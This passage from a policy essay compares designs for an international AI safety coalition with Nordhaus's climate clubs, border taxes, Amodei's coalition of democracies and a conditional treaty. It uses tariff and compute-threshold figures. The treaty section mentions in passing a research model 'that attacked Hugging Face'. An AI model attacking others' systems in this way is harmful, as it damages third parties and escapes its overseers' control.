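The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, analysed this problem for carbon. A government acting alone considers only the climate damage that its own country suffers. If damage is proportional to the size of the economy, a country with 10% of world output will set its carbon price at 10% of the efficient level, meaning the price that reflects damage to the whole world. Averaged across countries by size, this gives:

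> average carbon price without cooperation = efficient price × sum of the squares of countries' shares of world output

With ten countries of equal output, the squared output shares sum to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the average price is a tenth of the efficient one. With the real distribution of output, the average price is about 12% of the efficient one.

Voluntary agreements improve on this only slightly. As more countries join, the best carbon price for the group rises, and each member gains more by leaving while the others stay in. In the simplest version of the model, with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

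Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, through a tax or a permit market, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when the other high-income countries are already members and the minimum price is $25 a tonne.

| Annual effect on the United States | Stays out | Joins | Gain from joining |
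|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | +$7.0 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | −$8.6 billion | +$35.5 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by letting others cut emissions. With the tariff, staying out of the coalition costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings in $36.7 billion because it can then put tariffs on the countries still outside.

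Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined the coalition when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2–3% brought in nearly every region, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions that deeply cost many of them more than the tariff did.

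An AI club would probably face the same limit. A modest penalty might persuade governments to require safety tests, but not to stop their laboratories from training larger models. The countries with the most to give up, the United States and China, would also be the hardest to recruit. In Nordhaus's model, South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, joined in 45% of the combinations that included a tariff, compared with 88% for Canada.

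The results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. In that case, members gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers, so the threat to impose it is believable. This answers Barrett's worry that governments won't carry out penalties that hurt themselves, but only if the assumption holds.

### Do clubs achieve more than border taxes?

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour dropped that assumption in their comparison of clubs and border taxes, mentioned earlier. Their model uses 2014 data and covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries.

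In a simulation where each government chose the carbon tax that was best for its own country, world emissions fell by 5.4%. When governments also chose the border taxes that were best for them, the cut grew to 6.6%. A carbon tax at the efficient rate everywhere would have cut emissions by 41%. Border taxes therefore delivered only 3.4% of the additional reduction that cooperation could have achieved.

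Farrokhi and Lashkaripour identify three limits of the border taxes they study. The taxes depend on the average emissions of a country's industry, so a single factory gains nothing by becoming cleaner, though they note that this may apply less to the EU's charge. The taxes also do not cover goods and services that never cross a border, and they do not prevent leakage through fuel prices.

In the club version, a few core countries commit first and penalise outsiders. The others then decide whether to join, and those that stay out can retaliate with their own tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

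| Core members | Highest carbon price that every country accepts | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 a tonne | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 a tonne | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 a tonne | 28.0% |

When the EU and the United States formed the core, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey, joined first. Each new member made staying out more expensive. Australia and India joined last, when they would otherwise have faced penalties in almost every other market.

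The penalties in this model combine taxes on imports and exports and typically come to about 17%, which is much steeper than Nordhaus's. The model also assumes that the core countries follow the rules as long as the club leaves them better off than before. The last row of the table therefore shows how much China would add as a founder, but not how to persuade it to become one.

### A tariff on shoes for the conduct of a laboratory

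A penalty on imports regardless of their AI content gives the club more leverage than one on AI alone, because it applies to far more trade. Suppose an outsider sells the club $100 billion of goods and $500 million of AI services a year. Shutting out its AI services would cost it at most $500 million a year in sales. A 3% tariff on all the goods would come to $3 billion a year if trade stayed the same.

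The tariff also works on laboratories that have no foreign customers. Nordhaus argues that outsiders harm other countries through all their emissions, not only those from making exports. AI models can likewise harm other countries even if a developer keeps them for its own research or builds them for an army. The laboratory's country still exports cars and clothes, and the tariff would lead their makers to press the government to regulate the laboratory.

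Tariffs would penalize those exporters for something they do not control, and trade law offers little support for doing so. A tariff on one group of WTO members breaches the duty to treat all members equally, and often a promise to keep tariffs below a fixed level. The United States could defend its ban on shrimp imports by pointing to the turtles that shrimp nets kill, but a tariff on shoes has no such connection to AI safety.

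Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to permit his tariff and forbid retaliation. But an amendment to the WTO's equal-treatment rule takes effect only when every member accepts it, so any country the club wanted to penalise could veto it. Nordhaus also warns that the danger to the trading system is serious, so governments should adopt a club only if the climate benefits justify it.

An AI club could limit its penalties to AI services, chips and cloud computing. This would make the penalties easier to defend legally and provoke fewer industries, but the club would lose most of the extra leverage of broader penalties.

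A carbon club can still deal with nine-tenths of emissions if the countries responsible for the other tenth stay outside, but a single laboratory outside an AI club might cause a catastrophe that the members had spent heavily to prevent. Nordhaus acknowledges that his model leaves out thresholds of this kind and that they would call for a different design. But only a few countries have frontier laboratories, so an AI club that included them could cover most of the danger with far fewer members than a carbon club would need.

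### Five possible groups

The table below applies the hypothetical developer's costs to six groups of countries, one of which combines two of the others. Each group's assumed share of the developer's revenue is its share of world economic output in 2025. With those costs, the developer changes its conduct worldwide only if a group supplies more than 20% of its revenue. The middle powers are Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia.

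| Group | Share of world output | Response to a rule on conduct everywhere | Leading developers based there | Computing inputs it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | Complies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Design of most advanced AI chips |
| EU | 18% | Leaves | Mistral | The machines that print the most advanced chips |
| United States and EU | 44% | Complies | All of the above | Both of the above |
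| Middle powers | 12% | Leaves | None of the largest, though Google DeepMind is based in London | Most of the specialised memory for AI chips; many chipmaking materials |
| EU and middle powers | 30% | Complies | Mistral | Chip-printing machines, memory and materials |
| United States, EU and China | About 60% | Complies | Nearly all | Chip design, chip-printing machines and most refining of rare earths |

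Economic output is only a rough guide to where AI companies earn their money. American customers probably account for more than 26% of most American developers' revenue, while many Chinese developers earn almost nothing in the United States. The EU's result is close enough to the cut-off that slightly cheaper compliance would reverse it.

Acting alone, the United States can regulate most of the leading AI laboratories directly, without a trade measure. In a 2025 count by the research organisation Epoch AI, it also had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI supercomputers, compared with about 15% in China. But access to the American market gives it little leverage over Chinese developers. Access to chips matters more to them, and the United States needs other countries' help to restrict it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines,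 and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Even with that help, Chinese developers can train models abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance do.

Acting alone, the EU can get a safer product for Europeans, and some developers might comply fully rather than give up such a large market. But most of the laboratories it wants to inspect are in the United States, whose government can block the inspectors and threaten tariffs.

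If **the United States and the EU** acted together, an American developer would have nowhere comparable to go, and the two governments would have no reason to retaliate against each other over the shared rule. They could also stop most advanced chips from reaching an outsider if Taiwan, Japan and South Korea cooperated. The coalition's weakness is that China, the largest outsider, has its own laboratories, a large home market and open-weight models that other countries already use.

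Each of the five middle powers has less than 4% of world output, so a developer with these costs would ignore any one of them acting alone. Together they could get a separate, safer version of its product, and with the EU they could change its conduct everywhere. That makes the EU and the middle powers the most promising group if the United States refuses to take part. The group would still face American retaliation, but a threat against one member would be less effective if the others promised to respond together. But South Korea and Japan depend on American military protection, so they might not make that promise.

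**A group that includes China** would cover nearly all frontier development, leaving very little to leak. It is also the hardest to form, because the United States and China would each have to let outsiders check their laboratories while competing for military advantage. Members would then have to use trade penalties against each other, which members of the ozone treaty were reluctant to do.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

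In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes a coalition that starts with democracies. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against AI attacks, and refuse to use AI for repression. Amodei wants to make membership as attractive as possible and put countries that stay out at a disadvantage, so that others, ideally the whole world, join over time.

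At home, he wants independent experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. If coalition members used compatible tests, developers would not have to repeat them in each country.

Amodei would penalize countries outside the coalition mainly by denying them chips, and he does not propose a tariff on their goods or a ban on their AI. Denying chips avoids much of the legal trouble with import restrictions, and it can slow even a laboratory that has no foreign customers. But it works only while coalition members make better chips than outsiders can. It also gives outsiders a strong reason to build their own chips, and once they did, the coalition would have less to offer them.

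The plan aims both to make AI safer everywhere and to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, and these aims can conflict. The Montreal Protocol let a non-party keep its trade if it cut its CFCs, whatever its system of government. A Chinese government that adopted all of Amodei's safety tests would still fail his condition on repression, so the threat of exclusion gives it little reason to adopt them. That condition may be worth having for other reasons, but it makes the coalition less effective against leakage. The Decoder describes the plan as Cold War logic. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which benefits when its Chinese rivals cannot buy chips.

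Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, agrees with Amodei about the danger but objects to a closed group, because a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Inspectors therefore need access to wherever the risk is, including countries that members distrust. Ryan adds that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

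He would begin with a United Nations process on how to verify the safety of frontier AI, and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. A body broader than any one coalition would have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

Ryan is right that denying a country chips does not get an inspector into its laboratories, and may make its government less willing to admit one. But a United Nations body would also need the government's consent to enter, and he does not explain what a government would lose by refusing. He also concedes that verification has a poor record in biology, where talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

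The two plans could make up for each other's weaknesses. An open body would write the standard and send inspectors, and a coalition would restrict trade in chips and AI with countries that refused them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works somewhat like this, since its members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards.

### A treaty on development

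Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and risk management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Because the treaty would apply before a model goes on sale, it could cover research models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

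Countries would find it difficult to agree on a compute threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Nordhaus prefers a carbon price to national emissions targets partly because governments then have only one number to negotiate. For an AI treaty, they would have to agree on a threshold, a set of tests and a pass mark for each test.

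The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A group could still keep a list of admitted models, but it should review the list often and treat listing as permission to sell, not proof of safety.

A conditional treaty still needs a way to deal with countries that stay out. The closest AI counterpart to the ozone treaty's trade measures is the compulsory trade ban in the strong version of Trager and colleagues' certification plan. The ban would put heavy pressure on a country that imports most of its AI from members, but much less on China, which can supply itself and could supply other outsiders.

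Countries without frontier laboratories would still be worth recruiting. If Malaysia joined, excluded developers would lose revenue from Malaysian customers and could no longer train models in the country's data centres.

### What would outsiders get for joining?

A country with no frontier developer has little to regulate, so its main cost of joining a coalition is giving up cheap AI from outside the group. Suppose its firms save $50 million a year by using an excluded Chinese model, and staying out would cost the country $20 million a year in lost trade with members. It will join only if members offer something worth more than $30 million a year.

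Coalition members could offer a country computing power or discounted access to their models to replace what it gives up. They could also lend inspectors and pay for a national regulator, so a local developer could earn a certificate valid in every member country. Amodei suggests coordinating the approval of new medicines as well, so drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner.

Such offers are worth less if one member can withdraw them. The American order that made Anthropic suspend access to its models in June 2026 targeted foreign users, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government deciding whether to give up Chinese models would want a binding promise that a member in good standing could not lose access this way. Open-weight models already offer that security because nobody can recall them.

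Payments between coalition members can cause disputes of their own. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then offer one of them a better deal. Any division can be undone this way, so his club has no payments between members, though he would exempt the poorest countries from its obligations. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund limited the haggling by tying its payments to the extra cost of complying. An AI fund could do the same by paying for regulators and inspections at published rates.

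Payments do not resolve the complaint that poor countries must follow rules they did not write. According to Ryan, Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits. But many developing countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with an epidemic, so they have as much reason as anyone to care how strict the tests are.

Giving every country an equal vote would create a different problem, because a majority with no AI laboratories could impose burdens that fall entirely on a few members, who would then leave. The ozone treaty offers a compromise. Tightening the limits on a chemical it already controls requires a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most of the others. Rich and poor countries also have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the treaty's fund. An AI body could require separate majorities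 of the countries that have frontier developers and those that do not. Either side could then block a stricter standard, so members would have to agree on a reasonably demanding one at the start.
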